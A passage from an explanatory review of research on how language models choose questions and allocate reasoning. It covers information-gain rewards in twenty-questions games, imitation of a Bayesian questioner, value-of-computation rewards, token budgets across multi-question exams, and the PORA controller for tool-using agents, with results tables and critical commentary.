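| Qwen3-8B | Off | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | Off | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | On | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 |

Reasoning improved the questions less than the jump from 8% to 94% suggests. Singling out one of 40 cities takes 5.32 bits, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning gained 4.95 bits per game on average. Its questions ruled out nearly all of the 40 cities, but it rarely named the right one. It wasn't shown the list of 40, so many cities outside the list may still have been possible answers from the information it had. Llama-3.1-8B won most of its games without reasoning. When the players were shown the remaining cities, Qwen3-30B won every game with or without reasoning, and reasoning shortened the average game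 only from 8.0 turns to 7.1.

Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the two Qwen models considered while reasoning. Without the list of cities, the models considered eight to ten questions per turn but chose the best of them only 19% to 25% of the time. The researchers identified the best question with hindsight, which weakens this as evidence of poor judgement. A lucky guess at the target would count as the best question, even if it had been a poor choice beforehand. When Qwen3-30B could see the list, the best question it considered would have gained 1.40 bits on average, which is more than the 1 bit that a yes-or-no question can be expected to gain at most.

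Models must also decide when they have asked enough questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, wrote problems in which a known number of missing facts would settle the answer. On logic problems, models answered less than 1% of the time that nothing was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to pick the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, no model picked the exact set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of problems with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little, and in interactive tests they often stopped asking too soon.

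A bad first question did less harm than stopping early. Models that asked for an irrelevant fact first and a relevant one second ended up with enough information almost as often as models that asked for a relevant fact first. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which both have successors, so these results may not apply to the newest models.

Models also differ in how well they use the information they gather. Huang and colleagues found that models playing twenty questions differed substantially in how often they named the target, even when their questions were about equally informative. They then gave the same finished conversations to several models, and some identified the target more reliably than others. Information gain measures what an ideal reasoner could learn from the answers, but a real model may learn less.

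### Training models on information gain

Calculating the gain at every turn is slow, so some researchers use it as a reward in training instead. The trained model can then ask questions without calculating the gain during the game. Hartmann and colleagues' version, ASIG, uses reinforcement learning to make a model that plays twenty questions more likely to ask questions with a high estimated gain. The reward also includes 5 points for naming the target and deducts 1 for each question that doesn't name it.

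ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model in categories it had not been trained on. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The smaller model also began to guess specific targets earlier, which the second part of the reward directly encourages. Hartmann and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two parts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding information.

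They then tested the trained models on MediQ, a medical benchmark in which a model can question a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question. The training hardly transferred. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one.

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to reason before asking a question, and rewarded it for the expected gain of the question it chose. To score questions without relying on the model's own beliefs, they fixed a list of 200 animals and had GPT-5, a much stronger model, predict the answer to each question for each animal.

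The trained model found 43.3% of the animals within 20 questions. Although it had trained only on animals, it also found 40.7% of plants, but only 17.3% of celebrities. It found more targets than the untrained model in all four categories tested. Before training, letting the Gemma model reason before asking questions lowered its success rate in every category, the opposite of what Pedrozo and colleagues found with Qwen.

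Averaging the reward over possible answers also mattered. When Kriz and colleagues instead rewarded the gain from the answer the model actually received, success on animals fell from 43.3% to 34.0%. This reward is noisier because a good question can get an unlucky answer. On celebrities, however, the noisier reward did better, at 23.3%.

Another of their experiments shows how much a poor set of hypotheses can hurt performance. They trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, then tested both on animals in general. The first found 41.3% of the targets and the second only 16.7%. The second model's training reward gave no credit for asking whether the animal was a mammal, since every animal on its list was one. It did worse than the first even when the target was a mammal.

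Kriz and colleagues report that their model also beat BED-LLM and ASIG on most categories. It took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM. The comparison with ASIG is less informative because they removed ASIG's reward for naming the target to compare the information rewards alone.

For the medical test, they built three versions of the game twenty questions, covering skin, neurological and digestive diseases, each with its own list of 50 diseases, and trained a separate model on them. This model then asked five questions about each MediQ case, and GPT-5 chose the final answer from the conversation. The number of correct answers rose from 86 to 90 out of 95 on skin diseases that were not in the training lists, and from 78 to 83 out of 92 in other medical specialties. This is better transfer than ASIG achieved, but nine extra correct answers are weak evidence, and the model had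 already been trained on medical questions. Accuracy on MediQ is also a poor measure of how useful the questions were, since Huang and colleagues found that one model could answer 60–70% of the cases from the initial information alone.

### Looking more than one question ahead

The information rewards described so far measure only what the next answer reveals. Greedy choices can be poor when the first question affects how well later ones can split the remaining possibilities. A player who has to put each question into words also can't always find an even split.

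Kriz and colleagues measured how much looking more than one question ahead could help. They took 160 positions from games about animals and had GPT-5 propose four next questions for each. For each question, they simulated eight continuations. They then compared the question with the highest gain on the next answer to the one with the highest estimated gain over two or three questions.

| Questions asked | Animals left after a one-step choice | Animals left after a longer-horizon choice |
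|---|---|---|
| Two | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Three | 20.3 | 18.0 |

The one-step choice left fewer animals after the first question, but looking further ahead did better by roughly 0.12 bits after two questions and 0.17 after three. Some of this small advantage may be luck, because with only eight continuations per question, the rule can select a question whose simulated games happened to go well.

This tested questions proposed by GPT-5, not the trained Gemma models. When Kriz and colleagues trained Gemma on its gain over two questions instead of one, the average gain over three questions rose by only about 0.017 bits per question.

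Looking two tests ahead helped far more in an artificial problem with 32 possible diseases. There were three sets of disease tests, only one of which worked for a given patient. A separate test showed which set worked but gave no information about the disease, much like the test that showed whether a photograph was a negative. A model trained to look two tests ahead learned to run this test first. After five tests, its results identified the disease 75% of the time, compared with 30% for a model trained to look one test ahead. Each figure comes from a single training run, but theory predicts a large difference in this problem.

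### Imitating a Bayesian questioner

When the rules of a task are fully known, a small conventional program can calculate good questions, and a language model can learn to imitate the program. For *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote a program that updates its probabilities after each answer and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They recorded it playing several thousand practice games and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the records. In one version, the model also learned to write down the program's current probabilities before each question.

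| Task | Llama before training | Llama after training | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out three hidden logic circuits exactly, with 18 questions | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Recommend a film after 10 questions (0 is the best possible rank, 1 the worst) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Guess a word from a list of 40, with letter clues | 32 attempts | 3.4 attempts | 2.3 attempts |

The strongest language model in the benchmark's published 2025 results got 39.8% of individual circuits right, while the trained Llama got 97.4%. Writing down beliefs made little difference with the circuits, because the answers to the questions make up most of the solution. A model that copied only the questions solved 92% of the circuit games. In the other two tasks, these question-only models gathered much of the information but often failed to turn it into the right decision. Writing down beliefs fixed much of this problem.

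Li and colleagues also varied the program that the models learned from. Models learned more from a version that maximized information gain than from one that asked random questions. Making the program's probabilities more exact did not consistently help.

The models' learning was specific to each task. When Li and colleagues left one of the three tasks out of training, the model improved little on it. The method thus gives a language model a fast copy of a known procedure, but a designer who can write the program for a task could also run that program directly.

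### A reward for reasoning selectively

Reasoning out loud helps models most on mathematics and logic, but many models write long chains of reasoning for every question. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to reason only when it helps, with a reward based on the value of a computation:

reward = log P(right answer | question and reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

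The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the right answer. The last term is a penalty of γ per token.

Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model would give the right answer with probability 0.2 without reasoning. A chain of 60 tokens that raises the probability to 0.8 has a reward of ln 4 − 0.6 ≈ 0.79. A chain of 100 tokens that raises it to 0.9 has a reward of ln 4.5 − 1 ≈ 0.50, so the shorter chain is better.

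The training repeats the following steps five times:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each practice question.
2. The program calculates the reward for each chain and keeps those above the average for that question.
3. The original model trains on the chains that were kept, and the new version writes the next set.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, which trains in a similar way but keeps every chain of reasoning that leads to a right answer, however long. The table shows averages over four sets of questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, with accuracy rescaled.

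| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted with examples of reasoning | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted with examples of reasoning | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

Compared with STaR, the new reward reduced the number of tokens by 23% and 32%. The differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. The models also adjusted the length of their reasoning to the question. In the best case, a model wrote half as many tokens on questions it could already answer without reasoning as on the others.

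The reward differs from the value of a computation in two ways. First, it uses the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, as the logarithmic loss does, but the value depends on whether the final answer is right. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 to the reward, although the model will still probably be wrong, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 adds only 0.8. De Sabbata and colleagues point out that a designer can also discard the chains that lead to wrong answers, which would limit this problem.

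Second, calculating the reward requires knowing the right answer, so the reward exists only during training, and it scores a whole chain of reasoning after the model has finished it. When the trained model faces a new question, it doesn't estimate how much the next sentence of reasoning would help. It may simply have learned that certain kinds of question need little reasoning, which would be enough to produce these savings.

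### Many questions, one token budget

An exam with a single token budget is a harder test, because tokens a model uses on one question are unavailable for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The models saw all the questions and their point values at the start, and could answer in any order, skip questions or return to them later. The study tested five smaller open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

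The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens. The open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached 23% in the long exams. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.17 with five questions and −0.48 with twenty.

Working in order is reasonable if all the questions are worth the same and a model can't tell beforehand which are hard. It is harder to defend when some questions are worth 15 points and others 1. Yet the average correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it never exceeded 0.11, even though the points were printed next to each question.

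To see whether the models had chosen well, Fan and colleagues ran each question separately with a budget of up to 40,960 tokens, recording whether the model solved it and how many tokens it used. They then ranked the questions in each ten-question exam by points per token. In one set of exams, the questions the models worked on matched the top of this ranking 59% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and matched the first questions in the exam 76% of the time. About a third of the tokens went to questions the model had failed to solve even with the large budget.

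Telling the open models to plan their use of tokens raised the share of questions they reached in the long exams from 40% to 54%. They spread their tokens more evenly, but gave no more weight to how many points each question was worth. In other exams, the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to work in order, and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

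A program that simply divides the budget equally among questions could do better on long exams, without any metareasoning. When Fan and colleagues divided the budget this way and ran each question separately, all seven models scored higher on the 20-question exams than they did with a shared budget, by 5 points on average. On the five-question exams, the shared budget was better by 2.6 points. Running questions separately also keeps them from interfering with one another, so better allocation does not fully explain the 5-point gain. Fan and colleagues did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may behave differently.

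### Training a model to skip

*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide whether each problem in an exam is worth attempting. Each exam has three mathematics problems of varying difficulty, which the model must take in order. Before each problem, the model writes a label that predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. A fourth label means "skip".

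In the first stage, the model learns the labels from its own past attempts, with "skip" for problems that it repeatedly failed to solve. The second stage is reinforcement learning on whole exams with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model earns 1 point for a problem if its answer is right and its label correctly predicted the number of tokens it used. Skipping a problem earns no points, but it saves tokens for later problems.

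The table shows average scores out of 3 on exams that put harder problems first. The trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is very small. The TALE-EP row shows the same model without the training, instructed to predict how much computation it will use before answering.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with TALE-EP | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |
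| Qwen2.5-1.5B, similar training without labels | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |

With 512 tokens, the trained model scored about five times as high as the best untrained version of the same model, and beat two much larger ones. The fairest comparison is with the fourth row, where the model was trained only to answer correctly within the limit. Compared with that version, the labels added 0.25 points when the budget was tighter than in training, and lowered the score slightly at 1,024 tokens. Most of the improvement over the untrained model did not depend on predicting token use.

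Some of the improvement may have had little to do with allocation. Even with a much looser budget of 4,096 tokens for three problems, the untrained model got only 21% of the points, while the trained one got 38%. Training probably also made the model better at solving the problems or at presenting its answers correctly.

The effect of problem order is better evidence that training improved allocation. With 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 73% lower when harder problems came first than when the same problems ran from easy to hard, while the trained model scored 14% lower. The trained model also did better than the untrained one on exams with four or five problems, although it had trained only on exams with three. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to skip is final, so the model can't try a problem briefly and then reconsider.

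### Pricing the rest of the budget

Agents that use tools face a similar problem within a single task. An agent that reasons too little before updating a calendar may write the wrong entry and need several more steps to fix it. But an agent that reasons at length before every step may run out of tokens before it finishes.

In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose between short and long reasoning before each step. To collect training data, they saved the state of a task partway through and had the agent complete it twice from there. The agent had a short reasoning allowance for the next step in one run and a long one in the other, then followed the same policy in both. The difference between the two final results shows what the extra reasoning was worth, including any later repairs it prevented.

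From such pairs, the controller learns to predict two quantities for a new state. Q is how much long reasoning would improve the final result, and G is how much processing it would save over the rest of the task. The controller chooses long reasoning if

Q + 0.05 × G − p₁ × O − p₂ × H

is at least zero. O is the extra allowance as a share of the remaining budget, multiplied by the share of the remaining rounds that come after this one. H is how far the budget would then fall short of funding short reasoning in every later round, as a share of the total budget. The controller learns the prices p₁ and p₂ as well.

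In one setting, the total budget is 8,192 tokens, a short allowance is 128 and a long one is 1,024. With ten rounds and 4,096 tokens left, O is 896/4,096 × 9/10 ≈ 0.20 and H is 0. If only 1,536 tokens are left for the ten rounds, O rises to 0.53. A long allowance would then leave 512 tokens for nine rounds that need 1,152, a shortfall of 640, so H is 640/8,192 ≈ 0.08. At the starting weights of 0.05 for O and H, the total deduction triples from 0.01 to 0.03, so long reasoning needs a larger expected benefit to be worthwhile.

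The table shows success rates. "Outside methods" are earlier systems for controlling reasoning or search, which ran with the same language model.

| Task | Best outside method | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value store | 44.5% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector store | 49.7% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary | 63.9% | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
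| Programming | 73.0% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Retail customer service | 72.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 95.6% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

PORA beats the outside methods by 17 to 33 percentage points on the memory tasks, but most of that gap does not come from choosing when to reason, because the same agent with a fixed allowance beats them by 20 to 30 points. Compared with the better fixed allowance, PORA is 3.2 points ahead on one task, 6.5 ahead on another and 2.6 behind on the third.

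PORA's savings are clearer than its gains in problems solved. On 126 programming problems, PORA solved 93 and an agent that always reasoned at length solved 92, but PORA used half as many tokens. On 500 mathematics problems, PORA solved 477 and the other agent solved 475, with PORA making 31% fewer requests to the model.

PORA comes closer to the theory than the other training methods because its controller estimates before each step how extra reasoning would change the final result. To check that these estimates matter, Yan and colleagues shuffled the training pairs so that the controller learned from results from other states. Success on programming fell from 73.8% to 65.9%.

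The estimates are still rough. Some controllers learned from 24 or fewer pairs of runs, and each run was done only once, so a lucky run could look like a benefit of longer reasoning. Halving the learned prices lowered success on the vector-store task from 81.3% to 72.9%, which is worse than always reasoning at length, and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%. Either the prices need precise tuning or the results vary widely from run to run. When Yan and colleagues repeated the memory tests with other language models, the differences between PORA and the fixed allowances were smaller.
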